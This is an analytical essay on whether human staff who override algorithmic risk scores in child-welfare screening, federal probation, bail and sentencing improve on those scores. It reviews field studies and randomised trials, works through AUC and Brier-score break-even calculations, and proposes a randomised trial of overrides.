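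The change was largest among reports with correct scores of 18 to 20, where the gap fell by about two thirds. Most of these reports would have had a flag, so staff needed a supervisor's approval to screen them out. The overall gap shrank in the tool's first year and later widened again, but the improvement among high-risk reports lasted.

In the table, staff with the tool have a smaller gap than either the score or staff had alone, so staff and the score each narrowed the gap left by the other. The score may have made individual screeners more consistent, and staff may have corrected for its heavy reliance on public records. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that screeners differed less from one another after the tool arrived.

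### Effects on children

A tool can also help staff make better decisions even if none of their overrides are right. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted the reports that staff screened out but where a child entered foster care within six months. These fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of all reports about white children, and from 3.02% to 2.70% of those about Black children. The drop came from high-risk reports, which suggests that the flag led staff to investigate some serious cases they would otherwise have missed. Other changes in the county over the same years might have contributed.

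A randomised trial by Marie Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills provides stronger evidence. Rittenhouse and colleagues summarise a 2022 version of the trial, in which child welfare staff had access to a computed score for a randomly chosen subset of reports. Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries. It also reduced racial disparities in contact with child protection services, especially among low-risk children, although only 4% of the children involved with the agency were Black.

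Hospital admissions are a better outcome to measure than removals or new reports because the agency does not decide who is admitted. The results suggested that the score freed staff to concentrate on other important features of the allegation. If so, staff and the tool each contributed something useful. But the trial compared staff who had the score with staff who did not, so it does not show whether the children would have been safer still if staff had always followed the score.

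### How staff explained away scores in Colorado

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed 207 reports. The county's tool calculates a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will be removed from home within two years. A score of 20 meant a 35% chance of removal, and scores below 9 meant less than 5%. The county chose at random which teams could see the score, so staff had it for only some of the 207 reports.

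Teams discussed the report and reached a view before they looked at the score. They accepted scores that matched their view, and Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which staff questioned a score that supported their decision. Staff who behave this way can spot a wrong score only when it conflicts with what they already think. If a team wanted to screen out the Nolans' report and saw a score that was too low, the team would probably take it as confirmation.

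Staff mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a high or low score conflicted with their view, they usually explained it away by arguing that the tool gave too much weight to a family's past or to a single problem such as alcohol, or that it left out local knowledge. In one case, a team screened out a report of suspected neglect that had a score of 19. A caseworker argued that the child had food and soap and had eventually got home from school.

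Some of these explanations identified real gaps in the tool, such as its lack of information about the current report. Staff screened out four reports because social workers or a substance abuse counsellor were already involved with the family. Other explanations were based on mistakes. Staff often assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, but the tool did not use criminal records. Staff had received three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the materials.

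A high score changed only two decisions, both times making an investigation more likely. In one, the team had planned to screen out an allegation of physical abuse because important information was missing, but took the uncertainty more seriously because of a score of 16. In the other, a child with a score of 20 already had an open report, and the team asked the colleagues handling it to look into a new allegation of sexual abuse.

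Eiermann and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the score and the decision, but with so few reports, their estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. A score ten points higher could have nearly doubled the odds of screening in, or cut them by more than half. If there was no link, ignoring the tool would not be enough to explain it, because staff judging the same long-term risk would tend to screen in high-scoring families even without seeing the score. Staff in Allegheny County did so before the tool existed. The Colorado teams may have been judging something else, such as whether the allegation described an immediate danger.

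The transcripts come from a larger trial by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, who published their results in 2025. Eiermann and colleagues, whose team included all three, report that staff who could see the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk reports but handled low-risk ones no differently. The two changed decisions fit this pattern. The transcript study did not follow what happened to the children, so it cannot show whether staff were right to dismiss the other scores.

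### What the allegation adds

Hotline staff have an advantage over most of the practitioners in the recidivism studies because they always know the allegation, which is important information that the score leaves out, and they hear it before they see the score. Federal probation officers often justified overrides with factors already on the form. One Allegheny screener pointed out that the score would be the same even if the allegation was that the father had killed the mother in front of the children.

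Unlike Meehl's broken leg, an allegation is part of every case, so staff have to weigh it even when the case is ordinary. This gives them many more chances to improve on the score, even if they are no better than probation officers at recognising exceptions.

Hotline staff also faced an easier test than staff in the recidivism studies. The studies of the fault compared them against a score with missing data, and the trials compared staff who had a score with staff who had none. The recidivism studies compared staff against a score that worked. When Cheng and colleagues made a similar comparison at the hotline, the score did better than the staff, at least on the outcomes it was designed to predict.

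Hotline staff can also have good reason to depart from an accurate score. Cheng and colleagues watched a screener handle a report about a child with a score of 20, the highest possible. The screener wanted to screen the report out because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing. The screener could accept that the family was high risk and still decide against an investigation, whereas a probation officer who lowers someone's risk level is normally claiming that the person is less likely to reoffend.

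## Does it matter whether a score is raised or lowered?

Raising a group by one level improves the AUC only if the group reoffends more often than everyone else at its old and new levels combined, and lowering it helps only if it reoffends less often. Most federal upratings failed this test. The federal downratings seem to have passed, but they involved so few people that one or two more arrests could have changed the result.

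### The break-even rate

Suppose staff raise a group of people by one level. P of them go on to reoffend and N do not. Among everyone else at the old and new levels combined, P′ reoffend and N′ do not. The move affects only pairs of one group member and one of these others. People in the group stay tied with one another, and their position relative to all other levels stays the same.

| Person in the group | Person outside the group | Points before | Points after | Change |
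|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffends | Old level, does not reoffend | ½ | 1 | +½ |
| Reoffends | New level, does not reoffend | 0 | ½ | +½ |
| Does not reoffend | Old level, reoffends | ½ | 0 | −½ |
| Does not reoffend | New level, reoffends | 1 | ½ | −½ |

Each of the P reoffenders gains half a point against each of the N′ other non-reoffenders, which adds PN′/2 points. Each of the N non-reoffenders loses half a point against each of the P′ other reoffenders, which subtracts NP′/2. The AUC therefore rises only if PN′ is larger than NP′, or equivalently if P/N is larger than P′/N′. This means the group must reoffend at a higher rate than the break-even rate, which is the reoffending rate of the others at the two levels combined.

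For example, if 1,000 other people at the old level reoffend at 10% and 500 at the new level reoffend at 30%, then 250 of the 1,500 reoffend and the break-even rate is 16.7%. Staff raise 100 people, 13 of whom reoffend. The gain is 13 × 1,250 / 2 = 8,125 points and the loss is 87 × 250 / 2 = 10,875. If these are the only two levels, the AUC falls from 0.654 to 0.646. Staff were right that the group was riskier than others at the old level, but its 13% rate was still much closer to the old level's 10% than to the new level's 30%.

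A downrating reverses every sign in the table, so it helps only if the group's rate is below 16.7%. People moved down from the 30% level would need to reoffend at little more than half the rate of their former peers. When the lower level has more people, as here, the break-even rate is closer to that level's rate, so a downrated group must differ more from its peers than an uprated group for the change to help.

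The AUC's break-even rate also depends on how many people are at each level. With 500 people at 10% and 1,000 at 30%, it would be 23.3%. The Brier score's break-even rate is always the midpoint between the two forecasts, here 20%, regardless of how many people are at each level. In the original example, raising a group that reoffends at 18% would therefore improve the AUC but worsen the Brier score.

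Jumps of two or three levels are harder to justify. When a group moves past a level, each affected pair that includes someone at that level changes by a full point instead of half a point, so people at that level count twice in the break-even rate. Suppose the example has a third level, where 150 of 300 people reoffend. The break-even rate for a jump from the first level to the third is (100 + 2 × 150 + 150) / (1,000 + 2 × 500 + 300), or 23.9%. A group that reoffends at 20% would improve the AUC if staff raised it one level but reduce it if they raised it two.

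### Federal upratings

In the first federal study by Cohen and colleagues, 7.8% of people without an override at the low and low/moderate levels combined were arrested within a year. Officers raised 928 people from low to low/moderate, about 670 of them by discretionary override. Only 3.6% of the 928 were arrested within a year, well below the break-even rate.

At the next step up, 787 people were raised from low/moderate to moderate, the same move that Hall's officer made. Their arrest rate was 12.6%, above their peers' 10.9% but below the 14.1% at which the move would break even. The margin of error was about 2.3 points, so their true rate could have been on either side of break-even.

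For the larger study, Cohen and colleagues published arrest rates by original and final level, from which we can roughly estimate rates for each type of discretionary uprating. The break-even rates below use the estimated rates for matched people without overrides. The upper figure in each range adjusts for the caseload's somewhat higher overall arrest rate.

| Discretionary uprating | People | New arrest within two years | Break-even rate |
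|---|---|---|---|
| Low to low/moderate | 5,100 | 7–8% | 13% |
| Low to moderate | 800 | 7% | 17–18% |
| Low to high | 900 | 7% | 19–20% |
| Low/moderate to moderate | 2,900 | 21% | 21–22% |
| Low/moderate to high | 1,400 | 20% | 24–26% |
| Moderate to high | 1,800 | 30% | 30–32% |

When officers raised people by one level from low/moderate or moderate, accuracy barely changed. Nearly all the loss came from raising people who had scored low and from raising people by more than one level. By this estimate, people who started at low account for more than four fifths of the accuracy lost through discretionary upratings. The total loss was small, about 0.006 in AUC for the whole caseload.

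The estimates could be off by a point or more, so they cannot show whether the one-level moves from the middle of the scale slightly helped or slightly hurt. They suggest that officers' judgement was least useful for people with low scores, who made up just over half of the people whose scores officers raised.

### Few downratings to judge

| Sample | Upratings | Downratings |
|---|---|---|
| US federal caseload, 2012–2017 | 27,200 | 250 |
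| Ontario adults, larger database | 5,900 | 370 |
| Ontario young people | 228 | 0 |
| Quebec young people | 181 | 19 |
| Quebec adults | 93 | 144 |
| Men treated for sexual offending | 17 | 13 |

Rules explain part of the imbalance. The grounds for overrides in federal policy all describe people whom officers are likely to see as dangerous, and California does not allow social workers to lower a family's risk level at the first assessment. Staff may also fear blame more for wrongly lowering a risk level than for wrongly raising one. If someone commits a serious crime after an officer lowers their level, the decision is on file, but if an officer raises it and no crime follows, nobody can show that the extra supervision was unnecessary.

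The federal downratings look better than the upratings. In the first study, officers lowered 62 people from low/moderate to low, and four of them (6.5%) had a new arrest, below the break-even rate of 7.8%. Officers lowered another 20 people from moderate to low/moderate, and two of them (10%) had a new arrest, below the break-even rate of 14.1%. Cohen and colleagues concluded that people with downratings reoffended at about the rate of their new level, but they urged caution because the numbers were small. If one more of the 62 people had been arrested, that group's rate would have been above break-even.

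The later study, which probably includes most of the same people, had similar results. Of the 175 people whose level officers lowered to low, 9.7% had a new arrest within two years, below the break-even rate of about 13% for those who had started at low/moderate. Officers may have lowered only the clearest cases, so they might do worse if they lowered levels more often.

The Quebec adults are the only sizeable sample in which downratings outnumbered upratings. Guay and Parent concluded that upratings and downratings produced different results, which is a good reason not to pool them. Orton and colleagues' Ontario sample has more downratings than the Quebec sample, but they are spread across several levels and make up a small part of the overall result.

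Pooling studies does not solve this problem. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight risk tools. In the studies that analysed overridden people separately, the average AUC fell from 0.674 for the original risk levels to 0.593 for the final levels. These averages combine upratings and downratings, and they measure only how well the levels rank overridden people against one another. The break-even test also requires the reoffending rates of people at the original and final levels who were not overridden.

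An agency with good records could run the test itself. The federal system would need about 300 people lowered from low/moderate to low risk, five times as many as the first study had, to estimate their arrest rate to within three percentage points.

### What each error costs

Unnecessary upratings take up staff time. In the first federal study, officers had contact with low-risk people without an override, or with people who knew them, an average of 1.1 times a month. For people whom officers raised from low to high, the average was 3.1, close to the 3.3 for people who had scored high. If the people with upratings would otherwise have had as many contacts as their peers without an override, the upratings added about 6,700 contacts a month, enough to supervise about 2,000 people who scored high.

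Closer supervision can also harm the person under it. *Intensive community supervision for high risk offenders does little to reduce crime* (LSE, 2015), an article by researchers about their own study in Philadelphia, reported that intensive probation had little effect on crime but led to more rule violations, more court hearings and eventually more jail time. The people in the study were high risk. A jail term for missed appointments would be an especially poor result for someone who was unlikely to reoffend. Neither federal study would count that jail term as an error, because both exclude arrests for technical violations.

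Another possible harm is an increase in reoffending. The risk principle, a widely used rule in corrections, holds that the intensity of supervision and treatment should match a person's risk. A Wisconsin Department of Justice summary describes a review of seven meta-analyses, in which intensive programmes did not reduce reoffending among low-risk people and sometimes increased it. The review suggested that this was because the programmes brought low-risk people into contact with higher-risk people and disrupted the family ties and jobs that had kept their risk low. *Reducing the Harm*, a preliminary meta-analysis of programmes for lower-risk people, also cites earlier findings that intensive treatment and supervision had raised their recidivism.

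The average harm may be small. *A Quasi Experimental Evaluation of an Intensive Rehabilitation Supervision Program* (Bonta, Wallace-Capretta and Rooney, 2000) summarises meta-analyses in which poorly matched programmes, including intensive therapy for low-risk people, had an average effect of −0.03, and sanctions that ignored risk and needs had one of −0.02. These effects are correlations, and −0.02 corresponds roughly to a rise in reoffending from 49% to 51%. The figures also include people who were not low-risk, so the effect on low-risk people alone could be larger.

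The proposed reasons apply more to some kinds of supervision than others. Group treatment might introduce low-risk people to higher-risk people, but a second office visit each month doesn't necessarily do so. In the first federal study, 55% of low-risk people with an override received treatment through the probation office's contracts, compared with 10% of those without one. Some of them may have needed treatment, since a person with a low risk of arrest can still have a drug problem or a mental illness.

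Failing to raise someone's level matters only if the higher level would have prevented harm. Higher levels seem to have prevented little in Philadelphia, but a result from Minnesota is more hopeful. In July 2018, Minnesota's corrections department stopped assigning intensive supervision mainly by type of offence and began assigning it by risk. In *The Effects of Intensive Postrelease Correctional Supervision on Recidivism*, Duwe and McNeeley (2021) used the change to study 1,818 people released that year and found that intensive supervision significantly reduced recidivism. Where supervision works this well, leaving a high-risk person at a low level could lead to a crime that the agency might have prevented.

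In child welfare, the person who suffers from a missed case is often a small child. If the Marshes' social worker raises their risk level unnecessarily, the family may have to deal with an agency it did not need. If she leaves it at moderate and the mother cannot cope without the grandmother, the agency may close the case on two children who then go hungry. Many people would accept several unnecessary increases to avoid one missed case.

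### Accepting lower accuracy to miss fewer serious cases

The AUC weights every pair equally. A shoplifter and a murderer count the same if each has one new arrest, and needless supervision counts the same as missed harm. An agency that cares more about missed harm can reasonably accept a lower AUC.

In the earlier example, raising the group that reoffends at 13% puts 13 people who will reoffend under closer supervision, along with 87 who will not. That is about 6.7 people supervised needlessly for each reoffender. If the agency considers missing a reoffender ten times as bad as supervising someone needlessly, it should raise the group, even though the AUC falls. But supervision does not stop every offence. If it stops one in ten, raising all 100 people prevents about one person from reoffending, and the agency has to decide whether that justifies supervising all 100 more closely.

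Cohen and colleagues write that many federal officers similarly defended the sexual-offence rule because they considered people convicted of these offences untreatable and wanted the system to "err on the side of caution". In Quebec, Frechette and Lussier studied 15,744 adults and found that overrides were rare and concentrated in a few combinations of circumstances. They attribute these overrides to practitioners seeing a difference between a person's predicted risk and what it would take to manage that person. Someone with a low score may still seem to need close attention because of what could happen if the forecast is wrong.

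A lower AUC does not show that an agency's upward overrides achieved their purpose. To test that, the agency needs to choose the serious outcome it wants to prevent, such as a violent arrest or a child's admission to hospital, and count the people with that outcome among those staff raised. It can then compare that count with the result of using the score alone to raise the same number of people, starting with the highest scorers in the next level down. Overrides add something only if they find more serious cases than the score does in this comparison, because an agency can always miss fewer cases by supervising more people.

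The first federal study allows a rough version of this check. Officers raised 3,336 people to high, and the published rates imply that about 87 of them were arrested within a year for a violent offense (homicide, kidnapping, rape and sexual assault, robbery or assault). Among people who scored moderate and had no override, 5.3% had such an arrest. If officers had instead raised 3,336 people at random from the moderate level, about 177 of them would have had a violent arrest, about twice as many. Raising those with the highest moderate scores would probably have included even more.

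About 70% of these moves to high were for sexual offences, so the result mainly reflects that rule. The rule could still have served its purpose if it identified people who went on to commit new sexual offences, but the study does not report those offences separately. The only hint that such overrides might improve the prediction of sexual recidivism is a slight, non-significant gain in Orton's thesis.

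Closer supervision may have prevented some violence among people whose risk level federal officers raised. But it would have had to prevent about half of the violent arrests that would otherwise have occurred in that group for the officers to have done as well as picking people at random from the moderate level.

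## Could the supervision that follows an override explain the results?

Closer supervision could make some good overrides look like mistakes, but it cannot explain most of the poor record of federal overrides that raised risk levels. When an officer raises someone's risk level, the extra visits, drug tests or treatment that follow may prevent the arrest the officer predicted. Likewise, when a social worker raises a family's risk level, the family may get services or more frequent visits that keep the children safe.

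Closer supervision can also have the opposite effect and make a poor override look right, because staff who watch more closely find more problems. An officer who visits a home every week is more likely to find a gun there than one who visits every two months, and a social worker with an open case may notice maltreatment that nobody else would have reported.

### The same arrests, different explanations

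Suppose that under low/moderate supervision, 12% of people with low/moderate scores and 20% of people with moderate scores would have a new arrest. Raising a group from low/moderate to moderate then improves the forecast, as measured by the Brier score, if more than 16% of the group would have had a new arrest. Suppose also that police normally catch half of the people who offend.

The table shows two groups of 100 people whose risk level officers raise to moderate. Officers choose one group well and the other at random. Closer supervision may stop a third of those who would have offended, increase the share of offenders whom police catch to three quarters, or both.

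| Effect of closer supervision | Well-chosen group: offend | Well-chosen group: new arrest | Random group: offend | Random group: new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 18 | 24 | 12 |
| Prevents offending | 24 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| Catches more offenders | 36 | 27 | 24 | 18 |
| Both | 24 | 18 | 16 | 12 |

Arrest records alone cannot separate the effect of officers' choices from the effect of supervision. Twelve arrests could mean that officers chose at random and supervision did nothing, or that they chose well and supervision prevented a third of the offending. Eighteen could mean that they chose well, or that they chose at random and then watched more closely.

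The federal results fit the objection well. People with upratings had new arrests about as often as others with the same original level, which is what would happen if officers had picked riskier people and supervision had then lowered their risk. Closer monitoring is less of a concern in these data because the researchers excluded arrests for technical violations, though an officer's search can still lead to an arrest for a new crime.

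### Why the total arrest rate settles nothing

Cohen and colleagues considered this question in their 2020 study. Overridden people whose final level was moderate had a much lower arrest rate than those originally rated moderate. The researchers attributed the difference to overrides moving the same people between levels rather than to supervision, because 15.0% of all overridden people had a new arrest whether they were grouped by original or final level.

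The lower rate at the moderate level is not evidence of effective supervision, because the two rates describe largely different people. But the constant total does not show that supervision had no effect either. The number of people with a new arrest stays the same however anyone sorts them, and sorting them by original level does not show what they would have done under their original supervision. If closer supervision had halved their overall arrest rate from 30%, the total would still be 15.0% under both sets of levels.

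### Comparing people under similar supervision

A better reply is to compare people whose officers raised their risk level with people whose scores put them at that same level. In the first federal study, people raised from low to high had about as many contacts with their officers as people who had scored high, yet they were rearrested far less often. Supervision cannot explain that gap unless it works far better on people with low scores.

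This comparison also shows how effective supervision would have to be to justify each kind of uprating. Let a be the arrest rate of people who stayed at the old level, b the rate of people who scored at the new level, and g the rate of the people officers raised. Suppose the new level of supervision prevents a share r of arrests, both for people who scored there and for those whom officers moved there. Without it, their rates would have been b/(1 − r) and g/(1 − r). Under the Brier score, the move improves the forecast only if g/(1 − r) is above the midpoint between a and b/(1 − r), which simplifies to:

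2g > b + a(1 − r)

If g is less than half of b, no value of r is high enough.

| Uprating | People | a | g | b | Share of arrests supervision must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low to low/moderate | 928 | 4.0% | 3.6% | 10.9% | No share is enough |
| Low to moderate | 358 | 4.0% | 4.8% | 21.0% | No share is enough |
| Low to high | 1,272 | 4.0% | 4.2% | 32.0% | No share is enough |
| Low/moderate to moderate | 787 | 10.9% | 12.6% | 21.0% | More than 61% |
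| Low/moderate to high | 1,157 | 10.9% | 10.8% | 32.0% | No share is enough |
| Moderate to high | 907 | 21.0% | 21.0% | 32.0% | More than 52% |

More than two thirds of the upratings fail this test no matter how well supervision worked. The rest pass only if supervision prevented more than half of all arrests.

The calculation assumes that supervision prevents the same share of arrests in both groups. If supervision prevented no arrests among people who scored high, it would have had to prevent at least 77% of arrests among people raised from low to high to justify those overrides. But research on the risk principle suggests that intensive programmes help low-risk people least.

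Supervision may still explain part of the results. Officers may have chosen people who were somewhat riskier than others at the same original level, and supervision may have hidden the difference. If so, the federal studies underestimate how much officers knew, even though most of the overrides moved people too far.

### How much does supervision change?

A good estimate of how supervision affects arrests would show how much of the results supervision could explain. The 2020 federal study does not provide one, and the studies of intensive supervision in Philadelphia and Minnesota produced conflicting findings.

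The federal courts could estimate the effect of supervision from their own records. People who score 9 and 10 on the PCRA fall on either side of the cutoff for moderate risk, so they receive different supervision despite a one-point difference. If the arrest rate generally rises with each point but falls from 9 to 10, the drop is an estimate of the arrests that moderate supervision prevents, minus any extra arrests for offenses it uncovers. The method works only near a cutoff, and it fails if officers adjust scores to move people across it.

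### When a decision hides the outcome

Bail decisions create a more severe problem, because when a judge detains a defendant until trial, no one can learn whether the defendant would have committed a crime or missed a hearing if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

Child welfare studies have the same difficulty with reports that staff screen out and with children in foster care, who are no longer exposed to the risk at home. Probation studies mostly avoid it because people at every risk level usually remain in the community, where their outcomes can be observed. Supervision may still have changed those outcomes.

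Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to deal with the missing outcomes. They studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain, which they could reject. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime, so it was fair to judge their decisions by accuracy.

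For each judge, the researchers asked how many released defendants would have got into trouble if the judge had released the same share of defendants but chosen those with the tool's lowest scores. Keeping the share fixed matters because a stricter judge will usually see less trouble among the people she releases, even if she is no better at predicting it.

The tool would have released some defendants whom the judge detained, so their outcomes are missing. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Suppose that among defendants with scores low enough for the tool to release them, judges who release 80% see misconduct by 14% of those released, and judges who release 90% see misconduct by 15%. Extending that trend to a judge who releases all of them gives an estimate of 16%. If a judge whose overall release rate matches the tool's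 has a misconduct rate of 18%, her departures from the tool made her decisions less accurate.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and 10% did better. In their 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues estimated that overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The results were similar for different types of misconduct and different ways of extending the line.

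The estimated share of judges who did worse than the tool depends heavily on the method. If the researchers had assumed that all detained defendants would have behaved well, or that all would have behaved badly, the estimate could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

The successful judges overrode the tool about as often as the others and for defendants with similar scores. They differed in how they used information the tool lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

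Even this design does not fully separate how well judges predict misconduct from the effects of the conditions they set. The successful judges more often ordered conditions such as drug treatment or counselling, while the others relied more on money bail. Some of the successful judges' advantage may therefore come from choosing conditions that prevented misconduct rather than from predicting who would offend.

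### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Researchers including Kosuke Imai of Harvard ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In a randomly chosen half of first court hearings, the judge saw scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool based on age and criminal history. The scores came with a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets someone go without paying a deposit.

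The latest analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those in the trial. The researchers could work out the recommendation in every case, even when the judge never saw it.

| Judge's decision | Scores hidden (943 cases) | Scores shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
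| Signature bond instead of cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail instead of signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

When judges saw the recommendation, they departed from it in about a quarter of cases, and 70% of those departures were towards leniency. In most studies, probation officers departed more often towards severity.

Random assignment solves part of the missing-outcome problem. Suppose 75 of every 100 defendants would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Because chance decides which hearings have scores, that number should be the same in both groups. If judges give signature bonds to 60 of the 75 without scores and 62 with them, unnecessary cash bail falls from 15 people to 13. Researchers cannot observe the 75, but they can calculate the difference of two by counting the people in each group who received signature bonds and committed no new crime.

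The scores did not significantly change the judges' error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions alone. No hearings worked that way, so they could only calculate a range of possible results, but throughout that range the tool would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did. The evidence favoured the judges if unnecessary cash bail was counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then committed a crime. Below that ratio, the evidence did not favour either the judges or the tool.

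This comparison measures something different from the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, so the two results need not conflict. The case counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published in a 2024 version imply that the tool recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while judges imposed it on about 25%. A stricter cutoff produces more unnecessary bail even if the tool is better at ranking defendants. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by holding the release rate fixed. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first analysis of the Wisconsin trial, also suggested that the recommendations were too severe unless the county gave heavy weight to preventing missed hearings and new crimes.

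The trial also estimates how much the decision itself changes behaviour. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, showing the scores cut the use of signature bonds from 58% to 45%. But across the whole trial, 28% of defendants had a new offence when the scores were shown and 27% when they were not.

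Griffin and colleagues suspect that the tool ranked defendants poorly in Dane County and that bail deterred few of them. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would have behaved differently depending on the bail decision.

The bail figure gives a sense of scale, although bail differs from probation supervision. If closer federal supervision had prevented five arrests for every 100 people at the higher level, whatever their score, none of the six kinds of uprating in the first federal study would have improved the forecast. Moving people from low/moderate to moderate would have come closest, with an adjusted arrest rate of 17.6% against a break-even rate of 18.5%.

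### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's legislature abolished parole in 1994 and adopted risk assessment to limit the cost. According to *Assessing Risk*, an article on sentencing, the aim was to make room for longer sentences for violent crimes by imprisoning fewer people for nonviolent ones.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the effects of giving judges the scores. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but often departed from the recommendations, and there was no detectable improvement in public safety or drop in incarceration. In simulations, strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people.

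Stevenson and Doleac thought the pattern of departures suggested that judges had aims besides predicting crime. A judge may see youth as a reason for mercy even though young people reoffend more often. Such a departure could make sentences less closely related to risk even if the judge had not misjudged the risk. The Virginia results therefore show what happened when judges kept their discretion, but provide little evidence of how well judges could predict recidivism.

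### How far the court results apply elsewhere

The court studies show that supervision alone does not explain the poor average record of overrides. The bail study is the most relevant to probation because it compares human decisions with a score in use and accounts for missing outcomes. Pretrial officers there also followed a familiar pattern, recommending departures from the tool in about 8% of cases, nearly always towards detention.

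But a bail judge chooses mainly between release and detention, while a probation officer chooses how closely to supervise someone who will be in the community either way. Probation officers may also have known the person for months, which could give them better information than a judge has at a first hearing. Hotline staff are more like bail judges, since their decision determines whether anyone investigates. But they often look for immediate danger, while the judges' legal task was to predict the same kinds of misconduct as the tool.

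Research in Wisconsin and Virginia mainly tested whether risk scores helped judges, not whether overrides improve on the scores. *Man and machine* concludes that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Even an accurate score could have little effect if judges largely ignore it.

### A trial that could settle the question

An agency could separate the accuracy of overrides from the effects of supervision by recording every proposed override but acting on only a random half of them. Officers would write their justifications and supervisors would approve them as usual, but people in the other half would stay at their original level of supervision.

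To test whether the officers had predicted well, researchers could compare the arrest rate of people who stayed at the old supervision level with that of people who had the same score and no proposed override, since both groups would have the same supervision. To measure the effect of closer supervision, they could compare the two halves of the override group.

Suppose officers in the invented example propose 200 upratings from low/moderate to moderate. If they choose well and supervision prevents a third of the offending, about 18 of the 100 people who stay at low/moderate will have a new arrest, compared with 12 of the 100 who move up. If officers choose at random and supervision does nothing, both numbers will be about 12. Unlike the existing studies, the trial could distinguish these two cases.

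Closer watching could still distort the comparison between the two halves. Researchers could limit this by counting crimes that victims report to the police or, in child welfare, hospital admissions, because these depend less on what a caseworker sees.

Officers might also undermine the trial by watching people closely regardless of their assigned risk level. If random assignment left Hall at low/moderate, for example, his officer might still visit him every week. The agency could log all contacts, or transfer people in both halves of the trial to officers who did not know that anyone had proposed an override.

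Some cases should not be randomised. An agency would have to act on a credible threat to a particular person, so Hall might not be eligible for a trial. Closing the Marshes' case at random would also be hard to defend if the social worker believed the children would go hungry. A county could instead open every such case and randomise only the number of visits, but this would not show what would have happened to the family without help.

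If the trial excluded urgent cases, it could not test the overrides for which human judgement may matter most, but it would still cover routine ones, such as those based on a history of drug use. For these, the federal evidence gives an agency little reason to assume that the higher level of supervision is better for anyone.

The federal system has enough cases. Officers made 13,228 discretionary overrides in about five years, or roughly 220 a month. At that rate, five months of overrides would put about 550 people in each half, enough to estimate an arrest rate of 15% to within three percentage points. Testing each kind of rating change separately would take longer, and downratings are so rare that the agency would probably have to encourage officers to propose more of them.

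## Why do overrides usually add so little, and can rules improve them?

Researchers have proposed four main reasons why overrides add so little. Staff may double-count facts already in the score, confuse how serious an offence is with how likely it is, fear blame for missed harm more than for needless supervision, and seldom learn how their overrides turned out. Studies have tested only parts of these explanations. Agencies have responded with rules on the reasons for overrides, their approval and their frequency, but no study has shown that any of these rules made overrides more accurate. Improving the tool has a better record, and limiting how far an override can change someone's risk level would probably reduce the harm.

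### Counting a fact twice

More than half of the reasons federal officers gave for discretionary overrides repeated something already on the PCRA, which MHS calls "double dipping". This adds little because the score already counts the repeated factor. Suppose two people each score 8, but one got a point for a drug problem and the other got all eight points from other items. If every point represents the same extra risk, the two are equally likely to reoffend. An officer who raises only the first person's risk level because of the drug problem does no better than choosing between them at random. The override helps only if the tool gives that drug problem too few points.

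The federal studies do not report arrest rates by the reason for the override, so the effect of double counting on accuracy is an inference from what officers wrote.

This explanation also fits some agencies better than others. In Quebec, Frechette and Lussier compared 650 adults who had an override with about 15,100 who did not. Those with an override were less likely to have a current drug problem or to be frequently unemployed, both of which count toward the LS/CMI score. Staff raised the risk level in 76.5% of these overrides, whereas most changes in Guay and Parent's smaller Quebec sample lowered it. People whose level was raised had an average score of 10.5, compared with 20.6 for people without an override. Low scorers have more room to move up, but staff were clearly reacting to something other than a large number of scored problems.

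### Serious offences and likely ones

Staff were often reacting to the type of crime. Among Quebec adults who scored 10 or less, staff overrode the risk level for 29.8% of those convicted of a violent or sexual crime, compared with 6.3% of the rest. The share rose to 54.1% when staff also saw the person as intimidating or controlling, and all of those overrides raised the level.

MHS links this pattern to "dread factors", a tendency to give rare catastrophes more weight than common but milder events. The Quebec study is good evidence that serious offences prompt overrides, but it did not follow people afterwards, so it cannot show that these overrides made the ratings less accurate. The federal results suggest that such overrides would reduce accuracy, because people with sexual-offence overrides were arrested less often than the caseload as a whole.

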